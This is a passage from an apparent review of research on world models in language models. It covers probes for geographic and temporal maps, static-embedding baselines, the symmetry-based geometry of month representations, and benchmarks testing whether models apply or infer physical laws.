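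They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten positions in a set of Wikipedia articles where each change hurt the model's predictions most. Without one of the neurons for place, the model became much worse at predicting "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes there. The loss rose by 1.97, so the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of what it had been. Another neuron mattered most for climate classifications. These lists are suggestive, but any neuron would produce a list of ten, and there are no lists for ordinary neurons to compare them with. Both experiments show that neurons correlated with place and time affect the output, but not that the model uses the whole map.

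In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the representation of location in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. In the main test, they gave GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion weights, a city and its district followed by "is located in the country of". They adjusted the city's activations at the twelfth layer in 80 small steps, moving a probe's reading either closer to the true location or further from it, and then ran the rest of the network as usual.

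Moving the probe's reading closer to the true location raised the share of correct countries by only 0.18 percentage points. Moving it away lowered the share by about 50 points, to almost nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its best, so a more accurate location could add little. That is possible, but 80 steps in the wrong direction can also carry the activations far outside the range the network normally produces, where it might fail at almost any task. Random changes of the same size would have helped distinguish these explanations. Chen and colleagues included random changes only in a related experiment, where they had no effect.

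The related experiment used a separate classifier, trained to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. When the researchers edited Tokyo's activations so that the probe's output was the location of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea. This result is more persuasive because the scores changed in a predictable direction, but they changed too little to alter the classifier's answer of Japan. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, editing the model's representation of the board changed the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules required.

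Countries are also an awkward outcome to measure. If the probe's directions are partly made up of directions for "in Japan" and "in Argentina", editing along them changes the country directly, and the model need not use a map. A better test would have been to ask whether the edited Tokyo was nearer to Lima or to Seoul, since the answer depends on the city's location as well as its country. The evidence from GPT-Neo therefore shows that something correlated with location influences the output, but not that the model works with coordinates.

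Days of the week are closer to physics than cities are, because a fixed rule leads from each day to the next. Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe earlier research which found that language models represent the days on a circle and answer questions such as "what day is 5 days after Friday?" by rotating the circle. Moving five days ahead takes five sevenths of a turn, about 257 degrees, whatever the starting day.

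## Do word statistics alone explain those maps?

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, computed from how often other words occur near it in a large body of text. It has no layers to process a sentence, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". If a probe can recover the coordinates of cities from such vectors, finding them in Llama-2's activations is weaker evidence for a world model than it first appears.

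### Maps from newspapers and novels

The idea is older than today's language models. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, applied latent semantic analysis, an early method of comparing words by the contexts they share, to newspaper texts to score how similar the 50 largest cities in the United States were to each other. When they arranged the cities so that similar ones lay close together, the positions correlated with the real longitudes and latitudes. Counting how often the cities appeared together gave the same result. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, recovered the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings* in a similar way.

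These maps have no fixed orientation. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that Louwerse and Zwaan's data could not distinguish latitude from longitude, or a correct map from one with north and south reversed. A probe avoids this problem only because the researcher fits it to true coordinates, which supply the orientation.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than Word2Vec, a static embedding from 2013. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that this study covered only small models and a few hundred cities, but they did not try static embeddings on their own, much larger datasets.

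### The same probes on simpler vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, has done so for two of their six datasets, world places and historical figures. He kept their split of the names into training and test sets and fitted the same kind of probe to three static embeddings, averaging the vectors when a name had several words. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for place and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. For Llama-2, Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.88 to 0.91 for place and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death.

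The typical error at an R² of 0.59 is about twice as large as at 0.91, so the gap is larger than it may look. Fixed vectors still do remarkably well. To see how, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of place names in one part of the world. Names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while those further west are closer to American universities such as Purdue and Baylor. Names further south are closer to "dengue" and "Madagascar". Similarity to some of these words correlates with latitude or longitude, with correlations of up to 0.45, although none of the words gives a coordinate.

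Part of the gap comes from ambiguous names. Averaging the vectors for "San" and "Jose" gives the same result for the city in California and the capital of Costa Rica. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares these entity vectors with the others on the names that have an entity vector. The within-country and within-century columns give the correlation between predicted and true values after subtracting each group's average, so a probe that could predict only the country or century would score 0.

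| Representation | R², latitude and longitude | Median error, km | Within-country r, latitude | R², year of death | Median error, years | Within-century r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 175 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 150 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 109 | 0.14 |
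| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 124 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 84 | 0.12 |

The entity vectors match Pythia on places and Llama-2 on dates when measured by R², but their median error on places is twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's. The two measures can disagree because R² depends heavily on the largest errors. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison also favours the entity vectors. Each vector stands for a specific entity, such as one particular San Jose, whereas a language model has to work out which one is meant from the name. The entity vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

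Llama-2's layers make location much easier for a probe to recover. When Barenholtz averaged the vectors entering the first layer over all the tokens of a name, the probe scored only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as with static embeddings. At the best layer, it scored 0.88 for both. Much of the map therefore counts as learned, as a world model must be, because a probe of the same kind cannot read it from the input.

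### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz argues that this improvement comes mostly from sorting names into broad groups. About 96 percent of the variance in latitude lies between countries, so knowing each place's country is enough for an R² of 0.96, which is higher than Llama-2's. For years of death, 99.6 percent of the variance lies between centuries. Within countries and centuries, no representation in the table orders the names well, although this is where a map or timeline ought to help.

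The argument is much better for countries than for centuries. Suppose a model had a perfectly good timeline, except that it placed everyone with a random error that took no notice of where centuries begin and end. If w is the share of variance within groups, a linear probe on that model would have a within-group correlation of about

r = √( wR² / (1 − R² + wR²) ).

For years of death, w is 0.004. With Llama-2's R² of 0.82, the formula predicts a within-century score of 0.13, and the measured score is 0.12. For the entity vectors, it also predicts 0.13, and the measured score is 0.14. A blurred timeline would produce these low scores, so they are not evidence that the models merely sort people into centuries. Even placing people in the right century, out of nearly thirty, would serve most of the purpose of a timeline.

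For latitude, w is 0.04. If Llama-2's map were equally accurate but ignored borders, its within-country correlation would be about 0.49, but the measured value is 0.36. For GloVe, the expected value is 0.19 and the measured value is 0.07. Here the probes do seem to rely on information about the country.

Even so, Llama-2's activations contain more information about places than the ordinary probe uses. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to what remained. Its within-country correlation was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what GloVe's static vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So some of the layout within countries is missing from GloVe, or at least a linear function can't find it there. Large countries such as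 Russia and the United States probably dominate these correlations, so the results may show little about where towns lie within a small country such as Belgium.

### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same control to two claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported a direction in the activations of 25 open language models that separates sentences about pain from similar sentences about fear, sadness and other things. Averaged word vectors separate them too. Given one pain sentence and one comparison sentence, they score the pain sentence higher in 85 to 88 percent of cases, compared with 91 to 100 percent for the language models. The word vectors do much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences, where the figure is 66 to 71 percent.

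The other claim concerned emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which researchers at Anthropic had probed using stories written under instructions not to name the emotion. The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used a replication. Static vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. A story about grief can avoid the word "grief" and still be full of the words that usually accompany it. In both cases, the original researchers also changed the models' activations and saw the models behave differently, and static embeddings have no bearing on those results.

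### Why the months form a circle

Barenholtz shows that word statistics contain maps. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain why and predict the maps' shape in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026).

They start from how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would bring them together. If P_i and P_j are the frequencies of words i and j, and P_ij is the frequency with which they occur together, then

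M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

M_ij is 0 for unrelated words and at most 2. Training a static embedding comes close to choosing vectors w_i such that w_i·w_j ≈ M_ij, so any pattern in the table M must also appear in the vectors.

Suppose that how often two of the twelve months occur together depends only on the interval between them, which is roughly true in Wikipedia. Then January and February have the same M as June and July, or December and January. Let C(d) be the value of M at an interval of d months, and place month m at an angle of θ = 30° × m, so that a year is a full turn.

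To find the vectors, one looks for patterns of twelve numbers that the table only rescales. If each number is replaced by the sum of all twelve, weighted by the table's entries for that month, the result should be the same pattern times a constant λ. The pattern cos θ has this property. Each month has one neighbour d months ahead and one d months behind, at angles θ + δ and θ − δ, where δ = 30° × d. Together they contribute

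C(d) [cos(θ + δ) + cos(θ − δ)] = 2 C(d) cos δ · cos θ.

The contribution is a multiple of cos θ whichever month we start from. The month six months away has no partner, but its contribution, −C(6) cos θ, is also a multiple of cos θ. The same holds for sin θ, with the same λ, and for the faster waves cos kθ and sin kθ, which complete k cycles a year. The months' vectors are therefore made of sines and cosines.

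To get actual numbers, suppose that M is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each further month. A value of 0.5 for January and February would mean that they occur together 1.67 times as often as chance predicts. These figures are invented, but Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline of this kind fits the Wikipedia counts well, apart from the entries for a month with itself. Counting both ways round the year, C(0) to C(6) are then about 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03. For the slowest wave,

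λ₁ = 1 + 2(0.50 × 0.87 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0 − 0.07 × 0.50 − 0.04 × 0.87) − 0.03 ≈ 1.95.

Each wave with k from 1 to 5 gives the months two coordinates, r_k cos kθ and r_k sin kθ, with r_k = √(2λ_k/12).

| Turns per year, k | λ_k | Radius r_k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

If January is at angle 0, its first two coordinates are (0.57, 0). February's are (0.49, 0.29), April's are (0, 0.57) and July's are (−0.57, 0). The months form a circle in calendar order. Because this circle has the largest radius, researchers see it first when they look for the directions in which the vectors vary most. In the next two coordinates the months go round twice, so January and July coincide. Adding one of these coordinates to the circle bends it into a saddle, which researchers in this field call a Pringle, after the crisp.

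Storan and colleagues measured the angles between months in embeddings trained on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The median angle between neighbouring months was 31 degrees in the first plane, where the theory predicts 30, and 66 degrees in the second, where it predicts 60. Karkada and colleagues found the same circle in the activations of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion weights. In static embeddings, "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it lies closer to its place when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month.

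### Reading dates from waves

Years do not repeat in a cycle, so their vectors form an open curve. The slowest wave rises from the first year to the last, and faster waves add ripples. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the curve has kinks at the two world wars. So many articles concern those few years that how often two years occur together no longer depends only on the interval between them.

A linear probe can read the year because a sum of such waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error of a probe using n components shrinks as 1/n for years and as 1/√n for places on a two-dimensional map. Even one component can give a high R² for dates. In the limit where the association between years fades very slowly, the slowest wave is half a sine wave, and a linear fit to it predicts the year with an R² of 0.99.

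A probe's map also needn't extend to regions where the probe had no examples. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and for every representation, the predicted coordinates of the missing continent were worse than always guessing the average. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees. Longitude wraps around the globe, so a linear probe would fail this test even if the model represented the globe perfectly. With Europe left out, Llama-2's median error in latitude was 34 degrees. This failure is harder to excuse, because latitude on a globe follows the distance along the polar axis, and a linear probe fitted to the other continents should have found that axis.

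Language models did better than static vectors when Barenholtz left out blocks of death years. Llama-2 had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors, including the entity vectors, scored below 0. The language models' scores are low, but this is one test where they had some success and the static vectors had none.

### Removing the direct evidence

The circle seems to reflect more than which months people mention together. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set M to 0 for all pairs of months, as if any two months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts, and left the rest of the 25,000-word table unchanged. (Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they changed the table, not the sentences.) Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still had the months in a circle, in the right order, and the products of the months'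 vectors came close to the erased values.

The information about the order of the months comes from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" more often with "August", so each month can be placed by how often it occurs with seasonal words. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words cannot reproduce every entry of the table. It keeps the patterns that many words share, and altering 144 entries barely affects these. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

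Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each word i has a favourite time t_i, and its frequency rises and falls around it:

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t_i)].

Averaged over the year, how often two words occur together depends only on the interval between the times of year when each is used most. The assumption behind the circle therefore follows from the season's effect on what people write about.

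### From circles to the night sky

Storan and colleagues extend the derivation to other symmetries. For stars and constellations, they assume that how often texts mention two objects together depends only on the angle between them in the sky. Spherical harmonics, the natural waves on a sphere, then replace the sines and cosines. The three that vary most slowly are the x, y and z coordinates of a point on the sphere, so the objects' vectors form a globe. The next five vary twice as fast.

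This predicts more than the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found in language models. Storan and colleagues looked for the faster waves in the same activations, and in five of the seven models the components appeared in the predicted order. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mostly the slowest waves, the next four the second set, and the third set followed. The fit is far from complete, since averaging over pairs of objects at similar angles accounts for about half of the variance in how similar their activations are.

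Storan and colleagues also tried to build the globe from text. They made static vectors from four old star guides totaling 131,000 tokens, and these matched the true positions of 39 objects with an average cosine of 0.55. A perfect match would be 1, and shuffling the objects gave 0.22. Mistral's activations reached 0.92, and simulations suggest that static vectors would match that score with 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind. But the four guides were picked from 24 astronomy books because the objects' co-occurrence in them already correlated with their positions in the sky, so some agreement was expected. In the 17 million words of Wikipedia that had produced the map of the months, the correlation was practically zero. Text can therefore contain a map of the sky, but it is still unclear whether language models got theirs from such text.

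### What the statistics are statistics of

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, reached the sceptical conclusion early. In *Muddles about models*, he attributes a system's error, wrongly crediting a journalist with an interview, to "just correlations in word space", and adds that Gurnee and Tegmark's results do not change this. Barenholtz argues more cautiously that decoding cannot distinguish a world model from word associations; he does not claim that language models lack world models. He recommends reporting every probe result alongside static embeddings, and testing cases where word associations conflict with the facts, such as a town in Senegal with a French name.

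The largest model in his comparison is Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, so it only partly addresses the complaint about small models that Gurnee and Tegmark made against Liétard and colleagues. The current version of his paper cites work from 25 September 2026, so critics have had little time to reply.

The work of Karkada and colleagues suggests a different conclusion from the same facts, that "statistics or a world model" is a false choice because a network acquires a world model through statistics. The word counts have a circular pattern because the year is circular, and compressing them recovers the time of year, although no table of word counts contains it as an entry. This is a small example of the compression that Sutskever had in mind. Middle-earth fits this reading too, because the novel's text reflects a consistent geography that Tolkien had worked out, and word counts recover some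 of it.

The evidence is consistent with both readings, but they concern different claims. There is good support for the idea that text statistics mirror the world, at least for places, dates and seasons. Finding a map in a language model is therefore unsurprising, and is little evidence of what the model does with it. A file of GloVe vectors also contains a map, but does not use it for anything. To credit a language model with more, researchers have to show that it goes beyond the static baseline, as Llama-2 does in precision, or that changing the map changes the model's answers in the right way.

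Similarly, in the orbit experiments, Liu and colleagues found a rough map of space in the embedding table of the transformer that had failed to produce Newton's law. A planet's successive positions usually lie close together, so tokens for neighbouring bins occur near each other in the training sequences. By the reasoning that explains the circle of months, one would expect these co-occurrence counts alone to produce a map. The counts reflect which positions are close together, but not the force that moves a planet from one to the next.

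## Can language models apply the physical laws they can state?

The transformer trained on orbits was never given Newton's law of gravitation, so it could only have inferred the law from its data. Commercial language models were trained on text that states the law many times, and they can write it out when asked. Researchers can therefore test whether these models apply a law they can state to problems that require it but don't name it.

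### An inverse-square law without a name

Vafa and colleagues ran such a test on three leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used in-context learning instead of fine-tuning. The models saw five simulated orbits of 450 points each, with the strength of the force given at 10 points per orbit, and had to predict it at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them produced formulas that bore little resemblance to Newton's law.

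As before, one known force fixes all the others in the same orbit, because the force times the square of the distance stays constant. In the sample prompt that Vafa and colleagues published, this product is about 0.0212 at timestep 2 and again at timestep 5. At timestep 449 the planet is about 25.6 units from its star, so the answer should be

0.0212 / 25.6² ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

The masses were an obstacle for the orbit transformer but not for the language model here, because it receives the forces along with the positions.

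Another obstacle was that the prompt did not call the outcome a force, so a model had to notice that unexplained numbers fell with the square of the distance. It could do this without thinking of gravity, because sunlight weakens in the same way. Timesteps 2 and 5 are close together, so the match between them is weak evidence for an inverse-square law, but ten labelled points on an elongated orbit should be plenty. The model then had to write out hundreds of numbers, each of which takes two squares, a sum and a division. Even a model that had recognised the law might have made mistakes or interpolated between the known values.

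Random errors alone probably don't explain the result, since predictions scattered around the right answers would still have shown an inverse-square trend that the formula search could find. The way the masses appear in the recovered formulas is much weaker evidence, because five orbits provide only five pairs of masses, and many formulas can fit five pairs.

The test therefore shows that these models did not reliably recognize and apply the law, but it does not show whether they failed to recognize it or to apply it. Repeating the prompts with the outcome labelled "gravitational force", and then again with a code tool for the arithmetic, would help separate the two. The prompts already contained the positions, so the language models were not asked to predict trajectories, although The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *Harvard and MIT Study* reported that they predicted them accurately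 and got only the forces wrong.

### Knowing a definition and using it

Vafa also co-wrote *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a broader study of the gap between stating a concept and applying it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

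"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A small set of examples S is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A language model has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f* on all of S but differs from it elsewhere. The name comes from the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. If models can misunderstand in ways that people never do, a good exam result is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person.

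Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. They then had the models classify examples of each concept, generate new ones and edit examples to fit or not fit. The models misclassified about 28 percent of the examples, which the paper reports as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The table converts the paper's figures back into plain percentages for four of the models. The last column shows the results of a separate test, in which a model produced an example or a counterexample and then, in a new session, judged whether it was a valid example.

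| Model | Misclassified examples | Failed to generate | Failed to edit | Contradicted its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1 is a version of V3 trained to reason at length before it answers. It rarely contradicted itself, but it was no better than V3 at generating examples and was worse at editing them. A model can evidently be consistent about a concept and still use it incorrectly.

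Their automated test covers many more subjects but is harder to interpret. After answering an exam question correctly, a model writes related questions, produces both a correct and a slightly wrong answer to each, and then grades those answers. The average score was 0.62 on the doubled scale, so about 31 percent of the grades differed from the expected grade. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. But a model that answered every question perfectly and approved everything it had to grade would score 1, the same as guessing. Such leniency is a fault, but it is different from failing to understand a concept such as second cousins, one of their examples.

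None of the concepts Mancoridis and colleagues used came from physics, where it is less safe to assume that people who can state a law can also apply it. Physics teachers have known since the 1980s that many students who can recite Newton's third law will still say that a lorry pushes harder on a car in a collision than the car pushes on the lorry. Mancoridis and colleagues concede a similar point about the quadratic formula, which few teachers would say a student understands before seeing the student use it.

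### Familiar equations in disguise

It is hard to tell from textbook physics problems whether a model is applying a law or remembering a solved example. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) is a collection of 239 problems meant to separate the two. In each problem, the solver receives a short description of the variables and a table of numbers, and has to find the equation that produced the numbers.

For 111 of the problems, the benchmark's creators rewrote a known equation. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure: pick one of the input variables, solve the equation for it, and make it the quantity to be predicted. Applied to Newton's law, this could give

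r = √(G m₁m₂ / F),

which is the same law in a form that few textbooks print. Anyone who recognises the situation can derive it in two lines. The other 128 problems, from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, combine known terms with invented but plausible ones, so no textbook contains the answer.

In April 2025, the best combination of language model and search method reached 31 percent. That figure can't be used to judge current models, but it is still informative about the models of the time. The problem statement named the variables, so not knowing what the numbers stood for can't explain these failures, though it may have hurt the models in the orbit test.

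*PhysGym* (2025) lets a model experiment on simulated physical systems while the researcher controls how much the model is told about them beforehand. It was designed to measure how much that information matters. If a model finds a law only when given the usual names for the quantities, it is probably retrieving the law from memory. If it also finds the law without those names, it must have inferred at least part of it from the measurements.

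### Worlds with altered laws

A rearranged law is still true, so a model can still derive it from the textbook version. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by altering the laws themselves. It has 324 tasks, 27 in each of 12 areas of physics. The 27 tasks combine three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three settings. In each task, the model runs several experiments, choosing the values of the variables and getting the results from a simulator, and then has to write down the law.

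To see what this involves, suppose that gravity fell with the cube of the distance. A model that measures a force F₁ at distance r₁ and F₂ at r₂ can work out the exponent from

p = ln(F₁/F₂) / ln(r₂/r₁).

If the force is 8 at distance 1 and 1 at distance 2, the exponent p is ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. A model that relied on the textbook inverse-square law would predict a force of 2 at distance 2, so two well-chosen experiments are enough to reveal the change.

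The other settings place the law in a larger system whose remaining equations the model is given. For instance, the model might receive only the speed of a planet on a circular orbit. Under ordinary gravity this speed falls by 29 percent when the distance doubles, and under the altered law it would fall by half. The model would have to work out the force from the speed before it could find the exponent.

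Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found what they call a "clear but fragile" ability to discover laws. This ability declined steeply as the surrounding system became more complex, and even a little noise in the measurements greatly reduced it. Some sensitivity to noise is unavoidable. If both forces in the example above are uncertain by 10 percent, the exponent is uncertain by about 0.2, which makes it hard to tell 3 from 2.8 without more experiments. But a careful experimenter would reduce this uncertainty by repeating the measurements or comparing distances that differ more, and the benchmark partly measures how well a model does this.

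More surprisingly, access to a code interpreter could make the more capable models do worse. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the models ending their experiments too early, fitting formulas to the data they had, and settling for one that was good enough. Code helps a lot once a model has chosen the right kind of formula, but it also makes a wrong formula fit the data better.

The benchmark has stayed in use with newer models. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) scores answers on it in two ways. One is symbolic accuracy, where another language model judges whether the submitted law is equivalent to the true one, whatever the values of its constants. The other is an error computed from the law's predictions ŷ and the true values y on 5,000 inputs:

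RMSLE = √( (1/N) Σ [ln(ŷ + 1) − ln(y + 1)]² ).

The two scores can disagree, much as Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law agree about orbits but account for them differently. The added 1 also makes the error barely sensitive to small quantities. For the force of 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ from the orbit prompt, a prediction thirty times too large would add only about 0.001 to the error. A low error is therefore meaningful only if the quantities being predicted are not tiny.

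*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses other benchmarks and instead scores forecasts for experiments that the model has not seen. This avoids having to decide whether two formulas are the same. If the new experiments differ enough from the earlier ones, good forecasts require more than a curve that happens to fit the earlier data.

A model may score low in an altered world because it is bad at inferring laws from experiments or because it cannot set aside the law it learned in training. Comparing altered worlds with the real one helps to separate these causes, and both *SciGame* (2026) and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) include real and altered versions. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) starts with a control scene in which three balls obey ordinary mechanics and a grey tile on the floor does nothing. Fourteen further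 scenes each change one law. The control is useful because a model that reports strange physics in every scene might otherwise get credit for it.

### Physics in 2026

The leading models of spring 2026 still had trouble reasoning under unfamiliar physical laws. Dong Zhang's *Testing Frontier Large Language Models Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds. In the first, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a puck on ice would move at a steady speed while someone pushed it and stop as soon as the push ended. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, Decay World, has altered laws in four areas of physics.

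The models had to infer the rules, formulate them, use them to predict, and review the result. Each stage ran in a fresh session so that the models could not use the earlier conversation. They passed 6 of 15 attempts in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. With samples this small, 6 passes out of 15 would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 16 to 68 percent, if the attempts were independent. The composite score may also be strict. If an attempt passes only when all four stages do, a model that got each stage right 80 percent of the time would pass about 41 percent of its attempts, or roughly 6 in 15. The Decay World result is harder to explain by small samples or strict scoring.

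In the same year, language models contributed to research on gluons, the particles that carry the force between quarks, according to Anthropic's (2026) round-up of February's results. Physicists predict what happens when gluons collide by calculating quantities called amplitudes, and the expressions grow extremely fast with the number of gluons. The researchers had worked out the amplitudes for small numbers of gluons by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions, spotted a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. A version of GPT-5.2 with additional software around it then independently derived the same formula and produced a proof after about 12 hours.

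The researchers checked the formula against a standard method that builds amplitudes for many gluons from those for fewer, and against a theorem about gluons whose energy approaches zero. This is better evidence than an exam score. The formula was new to the researchers, so the model was unlikely to have remembered it, and the checks didn't depend on anyone's impression of how well it reasoned. But this is a single example, chosen because the model succeeded, and a model that can prove a theorem about gluons may still fail on a problem about a puck that stops dead. A physicist would be unlikely to do that, which is why Mancoridis and colleagues warn against judging models by the standards that work for people.

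An informal experiment shows what models can do with ordinary laws in an ordinary setting. In *LLMs predict my coffee*, a blogger asked several models for an equation giving the temperature of a hot drink over time, then measured it. The simplest textbook answer is Newton's law of cooling, in which the difference from room temperature shrinks by the same fraction every minute. This gives a single exponential. But the models added a second, faster one. GPT-5.4's equation was

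T(t) = 20 + 54.6 e^(−t/2920) + 25.4 e^(−t/68.1),

with t in seconds. The fast term makes sense physically, because a cold cup absorbs heat from the drink in the first minute or two, long before the room has had much effect. The equations from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 give temperatures of 64.5, 62.2 and 64.8 degrees after ten minutes. The real drink cooled even faster at first and even more slowly towards the end, and the blogger concluded that the models' curves deserved more trust than personal intuition. One cup is not a benchmark, but none of the models simply recited the best-known law. They adapted it to a situation in which it does not quite hold.

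In 2025 Vafa told MIT that "even for something like basic mechanics" there seemed to be a long way to go. The 2026 results make this hard to defend as a general claim about language models, though Zhang's altered worlds suggest that models still have some way to go. Models have become much better at using established physics, but there is weaker evidence that they can reason equally well from laws they have just inferred.

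### Does writing a simulator count as applying the law?

Language models increasingly leave the arithmetic to other software. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes an early example in which GPT-4o looks at the plot of an unknown function and proposes a formula with free constants, and ordinary numerical methods then find their values. A model with a code tool can go further and answer Mitchell's question about the Earth's orbit around a heavier Sun by writing and running a short simulator.

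One answer is that such a model has applied Newton's law. It chose the right law, turned a sentence into starting values and identified which number had to change. The interpreter did only what it would have done for a physicist, and we would still say the physicist had applied the law. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) already scores models on this basis. In the version of NewtonBench it uses, a model can submit an executable program as its hypothesis, and the program counts as correct if it is equivalent to the true law. Together, the model and the interpreter can also answer questions about altered cases, which puts them at the top of Andreas's scale, well above an orrery.

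The opposite answer is that the program applied the law and the model only wrote it in another notation. Simulating a planet is a standard programming exercise, and the web contains many solutions that a model could reproduce much as it reproduces F = Gm₁m₂/r². While the program runs, the planet's position and velocity are in the computer's memory, so the network need not represent them. By Li and colleagues' definition, a correct simulator is therefore not evidence of a world model in the network. If asked about the orbit without the tool, the same network might give an answer that contradicts its own program.

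The first answer is right about the combined system, which is what matters to someone who wants an orbit calculated, but the second is right that this doesn't settle the dispute about the network. Asking for an altered law does little to settle it either, because changing a single character can turn an inverse-square simulator into an inverse-cube one.

How a model handles a faulty program is more revealing. A simulator of the Earth's orbit with one-day steps works well if it updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the position. If it uses the old velocity instead, the program still runs without an error message and every line still looks like Newton's law, but the Earth drifts outwards and ends the year about 18 percent further from the Sun. To catch the mistake, a model has to know that a lone planet's energy should stay constant, notice that it changes in the output,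 and trace the drift to the order of two lines.

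## Can language models continue a physical trajectory from numbers alone?

A language model can also forecast a physical system from a list of past measurements. If the prompt doesn't name the system or its quantities, the model has no cue for recalling a law and has to work from the numbers. Models trained on text do this surprisingly well, and their forecasts improve as the list gets longer. But a simple procedure that finds an earlier stretch similar to the latest measurements and copies what followed it also improves with a longer list.

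### Writing a trajectory as digits

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of writing a series of measurements as text, with commas between the values, and having GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 continue it without instructions or fine-tuning.

The way numbers are encoded strongly affects the forecasts. Decimal points waste tokens, so Gruver and colleagues fixed the number of decimal places and dropped the points. With two places, 0.123, 1.23 and 12.3 become 12, 123 and 1230. GPT-3's tokenizer splits long numbers unevenly. For example, it splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing a single digit can move the splits. Putting spaces between the digits gives each digit its own token. LLaMA-2's tokenizer already separates digits, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse.

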